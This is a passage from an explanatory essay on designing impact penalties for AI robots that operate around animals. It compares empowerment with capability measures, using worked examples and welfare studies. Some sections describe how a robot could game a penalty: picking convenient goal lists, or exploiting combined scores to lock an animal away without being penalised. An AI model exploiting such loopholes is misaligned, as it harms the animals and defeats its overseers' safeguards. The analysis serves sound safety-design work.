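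The pig might have one flap that opens onto food and another that opens onto water. If the robot swaps the food and the water, a hungry pig goes to its usual flap and finds water. An empowerment penalty doesn't register this change. Capability does, but only for as long as the behavioural model predicts that the pig will keep using the old flap. A pig that learns the new arrangement in a day loses a day of easy access, but under a model without learning, the measured loss would be permanent. Under a model in which the pig always knows the best route, there would be no measured loss.

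### How often the measures disagree

These examples are extreme by design. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. From each state, a person took a single step by choosing one of eight actions, and each action had five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to achieve the current goal.

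Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The researchers used Kendall's τ to compare how the measures ranked the states within each environment. τ is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of states and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Kendall's τ | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Revelation and the floor | 0.619 | 41.8% |
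| Empowerment and the floor | 0.581 | not reported |

The last row comes closest to directly testing the two proxies, because in this simulation ranking states by the floor is the same as ranking them by individual power. A τ of 0.581 means the proxies agree on which of two states is better about 79% of the time. This pairwise agreement matters more for an impact penalty than agreement on the best state, because the penalty compares only an outcome and a baseline.

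Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare how often the measures agree on the best state to a coin flip. But two unrelated measures choosing from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. The measures were also close when they disagreed. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked at the 96th percentile for revelation.

However, the researchers caution that their set-up favoured agreement, because every outcome was a goal, so there were no useless switches, and nothing was scrambled. Adding useless switches or scrambling can reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. Agreement also fell as the environments grew. The τ between empowerment and revelation dropped from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. An animal outdoors has far more outcomes and actions available, and many of the outcomes probably don't matter to it.

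### When more options mean less power

Heitzig and Potham's result that a fully rational person making one choice has at least as much individual power as empowerment holds at ζ = 1. For larger ζ, they prove the same for a version of empowerment that subtracts something for unreliable results:

I(s) ≥ max [ I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) · H(S′|A) ]

Here A is the action and S′ is the state it leads to. At the loose gate with ζ = 2, the right-hand side is 0.09 bits and individual power is 0.32.

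The inequality can fail if the person makes mistakes, as in Heitzig and Potham's example of somebody who picks the right one of k options with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). Individual power is then

I = log₂ k + ζ · log₂ [ e^β / (e^β + k − 1) ]

The first term grows as options are added and the second falls. For ζ above 1, the total peaks at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With e^β = 11 the figures are:

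| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.32 | 1.87 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 55% | 3.32 | 2.46 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 37% | 4.32 | 2.87 | 1.43 |
| 40 | 22% | 5.32 | 3.14 | 0.95 |

At ζ = 1.5 the peak moves from ten options to twenty, and at ζ = 1 there is no peak. So whether an extra option counts as a loss depends on both the designer's choice of ζ and how often the chooser makes mistakes. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, but that value is not based on animal behaviour.

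According to *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, it is unclear whether nonhuman animals are susceptible to choice overload. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that some are. In *Choice overload constrains mate choice independent of energetic masking*, Hemingway, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) tested 60 female Cope's gray treefrogs, which usually prefer males with longer calls. Each female heard one long call and one, three or seven shorter ones. The calls never overlapped, and half the tests included background chorus noise.

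The table compares the results with the formula above, using the two-call trials to estimate e^β separately for quiet and noise.

| Calls on offer | Chose the long call, quiet | Formula | Chose the long call, noise | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | used for the estimate | 68.8% | used for the estimate |
| 4 | 47.2% | 53% | 41.7% | 42% |
| 8 | 20.6% | 32% | 24.5% | 24% |

The formula closely matches the results of the noisy trials but overestimates performance in the quiet ones. After Hemingway and colleagues adjusted for chance, however, performance in quiet did not differ with the number of calls. With more calls, the frogs may have been just as good at telling them apart but had more wrong ones to choose from. Other signs of overload are harder to explain that way. In quiet, the average decision took 114 seconds with two calls and 163 with eight. Across both conditions, females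 made no choice in 3% of two-call trials and 18% of eight-call trials, and the formula doesn't allow for making no choice.

The second experiment fits the formula less well. Jarvis, Banks and colleagues (2026), in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, offered artificial foods to free-ranging swamp wallabies in an Australian forest. When all three foods were available, the wallabies seemed to choose at random, and they least often chose the food they had preferred in paired tests. Jarvis and colleagues suggest cognitive overload as the cause. The formula always makes the preferred option the most likely choice, so it can't describe an animal that reliably behaves this way. But the three-food treatment was not the experiment's main point, and only a few dozen plots received it.

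### Getting everything without controlling anything

Individual power can also stay high when an animal has no control. Suppose the farm robot carries the pig to the forage, the water, the wallow and the straw bed every day in a fixed order. The pig gets to whichever of the four it wants. With no discounting, each capability is 1 and individual power is 2 bits, the same as with four open gates. But the pig's empowerment is 0, because its actions don't affect where it ends up.

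Yang and colleagues argue for empowerment on the grounds that measures based on reachability or attainable utility may show no loss when a place remains accessible only because somebody else takes you there.

The theorem about floors and ceilings applies only when no path fulfils more than one goal, so the pig's tour doesn't violate it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues meet this condition by counting only the first goal the individual reaches. Under that rule the pig always gets forage, whatever it wanted, so its individual power drops to 0 bits.

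They also derive a floor for goals that overlap:

Rev(s) ≥ p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Here p is how often the individual gets what it is pursuing, and q is the share of all goals that a path fulfils on average. On the tour both are 1, and the floor is 0. If a free pig gets what it wants 80% of the time and the average path fulfils one goal in four, the floor is 0.96 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose estimating p and q from records of a working system to monitor how much power its users retain. This is difficult for a pig because calculating p requires knowing what the pig wanted each time.

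### When the list of goals is wrong

The movable objects in the pig's pen are useless only by assumption. A real pig may want to push things around. If the designer leaves that off the list of goals, the robot can bolt down every object without lowering the pig's measured capability, while empowerment in the locked pen falls from 9 bits to 0. Likewise, a designer who inferred the hedgehog's goals before the garden had a feeding bed would miss the harm from the northern fence, which lowers the hedgehog's two-step empowerment by 0.53 bits.

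In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when an assistant has the wrong list of possible human goals. A simulated human stood in a grid, trapped by blocks that only the assistant could move. One assistant inferred the goal from the human's movements, and another tried to increase the human's empowerment. The table shows how often the human reached its goal in 100 trials.

| Assistant | Human trapped in a corner | Human trapped in the centre |
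|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither of them true | 92% | 55% |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 90% | 50% |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 100% |

The inferring assistant failed when it put a block on the true goal. The human then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither of them moved again. An assistant that increased empowerment would have moved the block, but it was slower. In the centre, the human took 4.8 steps on average with its help, compared with 2.6 when the inferring assistant had a short and correct list.

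This is good evidence against relying on one inferred goal, but weaker evidence against attainable utility, which can protect many goals at once. The assistant that considered every space had the true goal on its list but still failed half the time in the centre, so its problem was inferring the goal badly. The advantage also depends on estimating empowerment well. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* found that, on harder versions of the grid with more blocks, the method of Du and colleagues did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

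A list of goals can also be wrong in a way that favours the robot. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and goal sets, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot maximising attainment could game the choice of goals. A robot can't manipulate empowerment by changing the goals, because empowerment doesn't use a list of them.

A designer could therefore penalise losses of both empowerment and capability, but should calculate the two losses separately. Suppose the designer instead adds the pig's empowerment in bits to ten times its average capability, and penalises any fall in the total. Moving the pig to the pen with movable objects then incurs a penalty, because the total gains 5.30 from empowerment and loses 10 from capability. With 70 objects instead of seven, the gain would be about 14.7, so the robot could lock the pig away from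 its food without penalty. With separate penalties, the robot would be penalised for the lost capability however many objects the pen held.

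## Choosing the horizon, the actions and the senses

Empowerment needs no list of goals, but the designer still has to choose the *horizon*, meaning how many steps ahead to look; the *action channel*, meaning which behaviours count as the animal's actions; and the *sensory model*, meaning which differences the animal can detect. Whoever programs a simulated agent's body knows what it can do and sense, but for a real animal these settings are partly guesses, and a different guess can change which of the robot's actions looks worst.

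### How far ahead to count

On open ground the hedgehog can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n moves. An endless fence directly to the north leaves it the (n + 1)² cells on its own side, so it loses

log₂ [(2n² + 2n + 1) / (n + 1)²] bits

The fence reduces the animal's empowerment by 0.32 bits at a horizon of one move, 0.53 at two and 0.64 at three. The loss approaches 1 bit as the horizon grows, because the fence then removes almost half of the cells the animal could reach. The smallest penalty weight λ that stops the robot from building a fence worth 3 points therefore falls from 9.3 at one move to 3.2 at twenty.

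Real fences end, so the table adds a fence five cells long, centred on the hedgehog. It also adds an endless fence three rows further north, which leaves the feeding bed on the hedgehog's side.

| Moves ahead | Endless fence directly north | Five-cell fence directly north | Endless fence three rows further north |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
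| 5 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

The loss from the five-cell fence shrinks once the hedgehog has time to walk round it. With a horizon of eight moves, the distant fence scores worse, although the hedgehog loses no food because of it. With a horizon of twenty, the five-cell fence has almost no effect on the score, even though it lengthens the walk to the feeding bed from two moves to eight. This is because empowerment counts the places an animal can reach by the horizon, whatever the effort. Discounted attainable utility does depend on the length of the walk, so with γ = 0.95 the detour lowers the hedgehog's capability to reach the food from 0.90 to 0.66.

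The middle column also holds only if the hedgehog finds the end of the fence. *Active Inference* (2026) separates what an environment makes possible from what an agent believes is possible and what it can actually do. If the hedgehog keeps pushing at the same spot, the first column is more accurate.

Simulated agents show the same pattern. An agent looking one step ahead can have as much empowerment in a tiny locked room as in an open field. In the 100-square maze that Klyubin and colleagues used, an agent looking 100 steps ahead can get from any square to any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. With a horizon that long, a robot would receive no penalty for putting up a fence as long as the animal could still get around it.

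Short horizons miss effects that take time to appear. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a toy case in which an agent chooses between two actions at each step, and what it observes after two steps depends on whether its choices were the same or different. The first choice has no visible effect, but the two together carry 1 bit of information. Likewise, a feeder with a latch that an animal must lift and then push would add nothing to the measure at a horizon of one step.

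The right horizon depends on what the animal is doing. If one move takes a few seconds, a two-move horizon covers less than a minute of a night's foraging. The designer could make the steps longer, so that one action is an hour in one garden or another, but this would miss most of a fence's effects within that hour.

Migration needs a horizon of weeks or months. *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* reports that fall armyworm moths flew towards darker parts of the sky even when that conflicted with their natural migratory direction. A moth that turns away from a lit town has lost almost nothing after a minute, but by the end of the migration it may be somewhere it cannot live. But a longer horizon is not always better. Swallows are normally back where they started after exactly a year, and n-step empowerment depends only on the final state, so with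 a one-year horizon, losing a resting place along the route would count only if it kept some of them from returning.

A hibernating hedgehog needs hours to warm up before it can walk. With a shorter horizon, its empowerment is about 0, so the robot could wall in its nest without penalty. Waking the hedgehog would raise its empowerment, although waking burns fat that it needs to survive the winter. With a horizon of a day, walling in the nest would reduce the hedgehog's empowerment, since it could otherwise wake and walk out in that time. The measure would include the harm of waking it only if the horizon reached into spring.

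Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, avoid choosing one horizon by adding up the scores for many:

E₁(s) + δE₂(s) + δ²E₃(s) + …

Empowerment can be summed over several horizons, with a discount δ between 0 and 1 that makes n-step empowerment, Eₙ, count for less as n grows. In one experiment, simulated agents were trained to seek high empowerment scores and then tested on how quickly they learned to reach new goals. When the score used a single fixed horizon, agents did worse if that horizon was very short or very long. The choice of δ made little difference when the score was the discounted sum.

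The choice of δ matters more when comparing harms. Summed over twenty horizons with δ = 0.8, the hedgehog's total loss is 1.95 from the five-cell fence and 0.56 from the distant fence. With δ = 0.95, the losses are 3.36 and 3.46, so the distant fence becomes the more harmful one. Discounting replaces the choice of a horizon with the choice of δ, so somebody still has to decide how much next week matters to the animal compared with the next minute.

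### Which behaviours count as actions

Suppose a fox can stay where it is or move in four directions. Over one step it has five outcomes, or 2.32 bits. If the designer adds barking, scent-marking, digging and greeting another fox, and the fox can detect the result of each, it has nine outcomes, or 3.17 bits. If the designer also splits barking into twelve types of call, it has 20 outcomes. The table shows how many bits the fox loses under each list of actions, assuming that a behaviour that no longer works has the same result as staying still.

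| What the robot does | Movement only | Nine behaviours | Nine, with barking split into twelve calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fences off one side | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Paves the ground, so the fox can't dig | 0 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Makes noise that drowns out all calls | 0 | 0.17 | 1.32 |

If the list includes only movement, paving and noise incur no penalty at any λ, because the designer didn't list the behaviours they prevent. But each behaviour added to the list makes the loss of any other one count for less. After the split, drowning out the calls counts for 18 times as much as the fence, although nothing about the fox has changed.

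Splitting a behaviour inflates the score only if the animal can tell the results apart. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. If only the visible page counts, these are one action, but if the feeling in the hands counts too, they are two. The senses can also cap the score. In one of their experiments, the agent's sensor had only 16 states, so its score could never exceed 4 bits. Near the centre of its world, four actions were enough to reach that limit. If an animal were modelled this way, an AI could remove any behaviour beyond those needed to reach the limit without incurring a penalty.

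The obvious place to start when choosing the actions is an *ethogram*, a biologist's list of a species' behaviours, though its level of detail depends on what the biologist was studying. A specialist in fox calls might list twelve calls and only one kind of walking.

The designer also has to model the animal's physical abilities correctly. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put three simulated agents in a small world of blocks, where each tried to maximise the number of places it could reach within 15 steps. The agent that could climb one block at a time built staircases, the one that could fly destroyed blocks in its way, and the one that could do neither mostly left things as they were. The worlds shaped by the climbing and flying agents gave the other agents fewer options. If a robot's model of a hedgehog can climb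 like a cat, the robot will treat a low wall as harmless.

Their third agent also got credit for holes it could dig but never climb out of. By the same logic, a steep-sided pond adds to a hedgehog's options even if the hedgehog would drown in it, and the robot would be penalized for covering the pond. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, *sustainable empowerment*, that counts only states from which the agent can return.

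### What the animal can tell apart

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it. Two animals in the same garden have different Umwelten because they detect different parts of what is there. Empowerment depends on the animal's Umwelt, since by definition a change counts only if the animal can sense it.

Klyubin and colleagues showed how sensing affects empowerment using an agent that could push a box. The agent's actions had the same effects on the world whether or not it could sense the box. When it could not sense the box, its empowerment was the same everywhere, as if there were no box. When it could, its empowerment was higher near the box, because two routes to the same square might leave the box in different places.

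Whether the robot distinguishes the two fences can depend on the hedgehog's sensory model. Suppose that after two moves the hedgehog can tell only whether it is at the food, at the water, at its nest or somewhere else. On open ground that gives four outcomes, or 2 bits of empowerment. The northern fence removes one outcome and lowers empowerment by 0.42 bits, while the southern fence leaves it unchanged. This is the right answer, but the designer got it by deciding that food, water and nest are the differences that matter, so a sensory model can bring in an animal's goals without anyone listing them as goals.

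At the other extreme, suppose the hedgehog's sensations include a memory of every move it tried. All 25 two-move sequences now feel different, so it scores log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits, on open ground. It scores the same next to either fence, because pushing north and getting nowhere is still a distinct memory, so neither fence incurs a penalty.

Finer detail does no harm if it is uniform. Dividing every cell into four adds 2 bits to the score with and without the fence, so the loss is still 0.53 bits. Uneven detail is a problem, as an example in the 2013 review of empowerment shows. If a designer rounds positions to whole numbers, an agent that moves in steps of 0.2 seems to have more control at 1.5 than at 1.0, because a single step from 1.5 can change the rounded value.

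In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), Ji, Lin and colleagues found that too much detail caused problems for learning agents. When many continuous variables counted as outcomes, one version of their method gave high scores to tiny movements that achieved nothing. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot with a ball went to the middle of its arena when all 42 variables counted, and to the ball when only the ball's position did. In Crafter, a survival game, they counted only what the agent was carrying. Including health, hunger and thirst could have let an agent gain empowerment from being able to lower its own health. But a designer who made the same choice for animals would leave out health, hunger and thirst, which are among the things that matter most to them.

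People are likely to base a model of an animal's senses on their own. According to *Traffic noise reduces foraging efficiency in wild owls* (Senzaki, Yamaura and colleagues, 2016), owls cannot detect sounds above 15 kHz, while echolocating bats use sounds up to 120 kHz. People hear up to about 20 kHz. If a robot measures distances with 40 kHz pulses, its owner and an owl cannot hear them, but a bat may. Hosing down a path may remove scent marks that a fox relies on, and equipment that disturbs the local magnetic field may affect a bird that navigates by it. None of these effects incurs a penalty if the model covers only what a person could see or hear.

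### Light and noise that block no path

A robot can also reduce what an animal detects without blocking any of its paths. Senzaki and colleagues measured how traffic noise affects the ability of wild owls in northern Japan to detect prey sounds. They attracted owls with a loud imitation of a small mammal rustling, then played a quieter version 50 metres away, with or without traffic noise. They carried out 367 trials and analysed the responses of 78 owls. With traffic noise at 40 decibels, the quietest level tested, owls were about 17% less likely to detect the rustling than in normal background sound. In their statistical model, each further 10 decibels roughly halved the odds of detection. They estimated that the effect reaches more than 120 metres from a road.

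Traffic noise can lower an owl's empowerment by making prey harder to hear. Suppose a vole is under one of four tussocks, each equally likely, and the owl has to strike at one of them. The outcome is whether it catches the vole. If the owl hears the vole, it can choose to catch it or miss, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If it doesn't, every strike has a one-in-four chance of success, so its choice doesn't affect that chance and its empowerment is 0. Its average empowerment, in bits, therefore equals the probability that it hears the vole. If the owl always heard the vole on a quiet night, 40 decibels of traffic noise would lower the average from 1 bit to 0.83.

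This result depends on two choices. First, the calculation uses only what the owl knows, and information theorists call the resulting measure *contextual* empowerment. A robot that knew where the vole was and used this in the calculation would find no loss, because one of the four strikes always succeeds. Second, the calculation leaves out the owl's position. If position counted as an outcome, the four strikes would lead to four distinguishable places, and the owl's empowerment would be 2 bits with or without the noise.

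Senzaki and colleagues could not tell whether the noise masked the rustling or distracted the owls. The loss is the same either way, but distraction may fade as owls get used to the noise. Orlando, Passarotto and colleagues (2025) found in *Experimental Exposure to Noise Affects Hunting Behavior Already From a Young Age* that noise also affected hunting in captive-reared tawny owls.

Light can have a similar effect. Male glow-worms find females by their glow. *Artificial light impairs local attraction to females in male glow-worms* (Moubarak, David Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory study in which males walked through a Y-shaped maze. A green lamp in one arm imitated a female. All 44 males reached the lamp in the dark. The researchers then tested 29 of them under increasingly bright white light. The last column treats reaching the lamp like getting through the loose garden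 gate. The male can try, with the success rate shown, or stay away.

| White light (lux) | Males that reached the lamp | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 25 | about 70% | 0.50 |
| 45 | about 50% | 0.32 |
| 90 and 145 | 21% | 0.12 |

Some of the decline came from repeating the test, since only 67% of a comparison group reached the lamp on their sixth attempt in the dark. But at every light level, significantly fewer males succeeded than in the matching dark trial. Moubarak and colleagues also found that males spent more time with their heads under their head shields, and suggest that they avoid white light. If a male can reach the lamp but won't, the light has reduced his effective empowerment without reducing the maximum. The last column would then overstate the loss of maximal empowerment.

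Artificial light harms females too. In a field study, *Reproduction under light pollution*, Elgert, Hopkins and colleagues (2020) found that females who stayed under a simulated streetlight attracted fewer mates. Females exposed to artificial light did not move away from it, and some delayed glowing or didn't glow at all. Adult females hardly walk, so an action channel limited to movement would miss almost all of this harm. The light makes glowing less likely to attract a male, and a penalty can register that only if glowing is one of the actions. Noise poses the same problem for animals that call. *Hunting at the highway* notes that traffic noise reduces the acoustic space in which male frogs can attract females.

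### Approximating long horizons

Long horizons require approximations because the number of action sequences multiplies with every step. The 2014 block-world agents had 12 actions and looked 15 steps ahead, which allows about 15 quadrillion sequences. Salge and colleagues sampled 1,000 of them at random and counted the different places reached.

Random sampling tends to miss places that are hard to reach. If one sequence in 10,000 leads through a gap in a hedge, a sample of 1,000 misses it about 90% of the time, and the robot could then block the gap without penalty. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) illustrates this problem with a narrow bridge that leads to many options, and proposes a search that samples promising first moves more often. Salge and colleagues see an advantage in missing such places, because the estimate is then more sensitive to nearby changes.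 But missing them would be worse for an animal whose only way to water is a narrow gap.

Continuous movement needs other methods. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, estimate the information from random samples. They add a little noise when simulated movements are perfectly reliable, because otherwise every action would have a distinguishable result and every situation would get the maximum score. The noise can represent the limited precision of an agent's senses, so the amount is part of the sensory model. For an animal, it should come from tests of what that species can distinguish.

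*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) trains a neural network to predict from the outcome which actions an agent took. The more accurate the predictions, the more information the actions carry about the outcome. Ji and colleagues instead train an agent to perform many different skills and estimate how well an observer could tell the skills apart by their results.

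| Study | Actions | Horizon | What counts as an outcome | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klyubin and colleagues, maze | 5 | 5 steps | position | exact count |
| Jung and colleagues, simulated taxi | 6 | 3 steps | taxi's position, passenger's location and destination | calculation for every state |
| Salge and colleagues, block world | 12 | 15 steps | position | 1,000 random sequences |
| Schneider and colleagues, gridworld | 5 | 1 to 32 steps, and a discounted sum | position | exact count, or Blahut–Arimoto if moves can fail |
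| Ji and colleagues, Crafter | 17 | discounted future | items carried | learned skills |

None of these settings came from an animal. The learned methods also need a lot of training. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues' agent took a billion steps to learn to unlock seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, so a designer would need a simulated hedgehog realistic enough to train with. Ji and colleagues' estimate is in theory never higher than the true empowerment, but a robot using it could still underestimate harm, because the penalty subtracts one estimate from another. This happens if the estimate for the garden is further below the true value without a fence than with one.

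### Which rankings to trust

A designer who can't settle on one horizon or sensory model can try several plausible ones and check which comparisons between the robot's actions stay the same. The last column of this table uses the simple sensory model, in which the hedgehog can tell only whether it is at the food, the water, the nest or somewhere else.

| What the robot does | 2 moves | 5 moves | 20 moves | 2 moves, simple senses |
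|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts the hedgehog in a crate | 3.70 | 5.93 | 9.72 | 2.00 |
| Endless fence directly north | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Endless fence directly south | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Five-cell fence directly north | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Endless fence three rows further north | 0 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0 |

The crate is the worst action under every setting, and the endless fence directly north scores at least as badly as any other fence. When moves are reliable, that fence would score as at least as harmful as the five-cell fence or the distant one at any horizon, because every cell the hedgehog can reach with it in place is also reachable with either of those two.

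The five-cell fence and the distant fence swap ranks when the horizon changes from five moves to twenty, so the robot should not choose between them on this evidence. It could build neither, or leave the decision to a person. The northern and southern fences tie in three columns, and only the simple sensory model separates them. The designer can count the northern fence as worse, but that depends only on one setting that includes food.

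Agreement between settings is weak evidence if they all leave out the same thing. A floodlight would have a loss of 0 in every column here, because none of them includes anything that light could mask. Together, the settings therefore need to cover every sense and behaviour that biologists think the animal relies on.

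## Whether having options matters to animals

Both proxies treat a lost option as a harm to the animal, and it might be one for three reasons. Options may help an animal meet its needs. For example, a hedgehog that knows two ponds still has water after one dries up. Exercising control may also feel good, and lacking it may feel bad, whatever the animal ends up with. Finally, options may be good for an animal in themselves, even if it gains nothing from them and feels no different.

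Why options matter to an animal affects what a penalty should protect. If options matter only because they meet needs, a robot that carries a pig to food, water, mud and straw every day does it no harm, and measuring attainable utility over the right goals is enough. If control feels good, the same pig has lost something, and the loss is reflected in its empowerment but not in its capabilities. If options are good in themselves, the penalty should count every option the robot removes, including those the animal would never have used.

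### Choice, control and agency

In *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (2023), Englund and Cronin define *choice* as selecting from more than one alternative, and *control* as the ability to produce desired results predictably. An animal with two levers that do nothing has a choice of levers but no control.

*Agency* is broader. Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb (2023), in *The agency domain and behavioral interactions*, define it as the capacity for voluntary, self-generated, goal-directed behaviour that the animal is motivated to perform. Englund and Cronin reserve the word for engagement that goes beyond immediate needs, such as developing skills or gathering information. Browning and Veit (2025), in *Animal Welfare, Agency, and Animal–Computer Interaction*, quote the animal behaviour researcher Marek Špinka's definition of agency as "inner-motivated behavioural engagement with the environment".

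Špinka also distinguishes four levels of agency, which Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb summarise. At the first level, an animal only reacts to stimuli. At the second, it acts on a present need, such as hunger. At the third, it builds competence for later through play and exploration. At the fourth, it plans towards long-term goals, which seems less prominent in other animals than in humans.

Control, as Englund and Cronin define it, requires that an animal's own actions bring about what it wants. Empowerment requires only that its actions make a difference, and capability only that it gets what it wants. So the person with seven working switches and four closed rooms has 9 bits of empowerment but no control over anything they want, and the pig on its daily tour has full capability but no control. Both proxies also tend to miss competence-building, since a young fox that plays with a stick may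 benefit months later, well beyond most horizons.

*Updating the Five Provisions* (Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor, 2026) comes close to describing what a good measure of options would need. The Five Provisions are a guide to what people should provide for animals in their care, derived from the Five Domains Model for assessing welfare. The paper proposes renaming the fourth provision from "Appropriate Behaviour" to "Appropriate Choices", and sets two conditions for choices to be appropriate. The animal's actions must lead to meaningful outcomes, so options with the same consequences are not genuine choices. The choices must also suit the animal's abilities, since trivial ones don't engage it and impossibly complex ones may frustrate it.

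Empowerment automatically satisfies part of the first condition, because it ignores duplicate actions. But Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor want the animal to have control over outcomes that matter to it, and empowerment doesn't distinguish those from other outcomes. Nothing in empowerment corresponds to the second condition. Individual power can reflect that condition, but only if the behavioural model predicts more mistakes when there are more options.

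*Updating the Five Provisions* also allows that some restrictions benefit the animal, such as cage rest after an injury. A penalty with a horizon of an hour would treat the cage as a severe loss. Over a horizon of several months, the cage would increase the animal's empowerment if the injury would otherwise heal badly.

### An open door that few animals use

Zoos often have a public exhibit and a private area behind it, so researchers can open the door between them to test how access to both affects an animal. Owen, Swaisgood and colleagues (2005), in *Enclosure choice and well‐being in giant pandas*, compared four pandas when keepers confined them to the exhibit and when they could move freely between the exhibit and an off-exhibit bedroom. When they could move freely, the pandas showed fewer signs of agitation and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their urine, though they were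 active for about as long.

*Issues of choice and control* (Ross, 2006) reports a similar study of two sibling polar bears. When the bears had access to their indoor dens, they played together more and showed less stereotyped behaviour (repetitive movements such as pacing).

Kurtycz (2015) reports in *Choice and control for animals in captivity* that, when given extra space, the pandas spent 33% of the available time in their bedroom, but the bears spent less than 2% in their dens. A bear that is calmer because of a den it hardly enters seems to value having the option more than the den itself. However, the den may also meet a rare need, such as hiding from a sudden noise, and the sample was only two bears. The result fits both the idea that options meet needs and the idea that control feels good.

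The time an animal spends on something is a poor guide to how much it matters to the animal. Englund and Cronin describe work on American mink, which spent 300% more time in nest boxes than in swimming baths when they had both. Yet the mink worked much harder for access to the baths, and their cortisol rose only when they lost the baths. If a designer inferred goals from time spent, the nest box would get a weight of 0.8 and the bath 0.2, so the penalty for removing the bath would be a quarter of the penalty for removing the nest box. The cortisol results suggest that removing the bath should carry the larger penalty.

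Results also differ between species. Kurtycz reports that zoo chimpanzees groomed each other and showed other friendly behaviours more often when they could go outdoors, even if they stayed in. Gorillas' social behaviour did not change, but they became less active. The researchers interpreted this as calm, but it could also indicate boredom or helplessness, which Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb associate with low activity.

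*Resource choice during ontogeny enhances both the short- and longer-term welfare*, a study of young laying hens, tested the effects of variety instead of access. The birds already had litter and perches, and the researchers added other types of each. More choice was "at times" associated with more behaviour that suggests positive feelings. Some effects lasted into adulthood, and the birds with more choice also had better feathers and grew more.

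In *The voice of choice*, Rust, Clegg and Fernandez (2024) searched three databases for experiments that compared choice with no choice and found only 13 papers. Most reported better welfare with choice, and a couple had neutral or unclear results. Browning and Veit note that the review could not show whether the animals benefited from choosing or from what they chose.

New options can also harm animals. *The use of technology as environmental enrichment in zoos* (Hryhorenko, McWhorter and Whittaker, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of devices such as touchscreens and motion sensors. Positive and neutral outcomes were common, but some studies reported negative effects. According to *Welfare Through Competence* (Webber, Cobb and Coe, 2022), many designers have seen animals respond to new devices with disinterest, fear or "active destruction".

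In nearly all this research, researchers gave something extra to captive animals that had few options. An impact penalty concerns the loss of options, often by free-living animals that have many. Englund and Cronin write that more research is needed on how animals respond to losing a choice they have grown used to, and that most studies of choice and control used primates. The research is therefore only indirect evidence of how losing part of a lawn would affect a hedgehog.

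### Controllable and uncontrollable stress

Experimenters use *yoked* animals to separate the effects of having control over an event from the effects of the event itself. One animal can start or stop the event, and its partner experiences the same event without being able to affect it. *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom* (Schmidt, 2015) recounts a classic 1967 experiment in which Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to two groups of dogs. Dogs in one group could end the shocks for both groups by pressing a panel.

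The table shows the two proxies applied to this experiment, on the assumption that the first dog always presses the panel. The only outcome included is whether the shock stops.

| | Dog with the panel | Yoked dog |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks received | the same | the same |
| Empowerment during the shocks | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Capability to have the shocks stop | 1 | 1 |
| Afterwards | recovered quickly | showed signs of learned helplessness |

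*Learned helplessness* means that an animal stops trying to escape, even when escape has become possible. The two groups had the same shocks and the same capability, so neither the shocks nor capability can explain why only one group became helpless, but their empowerment differed. This is probably the best reason to include empowerment in a penalty for impacts on animals, because it shows that an animal can suffer from a lack of control that measuring capability wouldn't reveal.

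Capability is the better proxy once a dog has become helpless. A helpless dog that could jump to safety still has its full empowerment, but its capability to escape is close to 0 if the behavioural model correctly predicts that it will lie still. A robot that had caused the helplessness would then incur a penalty under capability but not under maximal empowerment.

Other experiments also suggest that animals benefit from control. Englund and Cronin describe monkeys that could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant noise. These monkeys had cortisol levels similar to those of monkeys that never heard the noise, while monkeys without a lever had raised levels. Buchanan-Smith and Badihi let some marmosets switch the light in their cages on and off, and Kurtycz reports that these animals showed more calm activity than a yoked group with the same light schedule.

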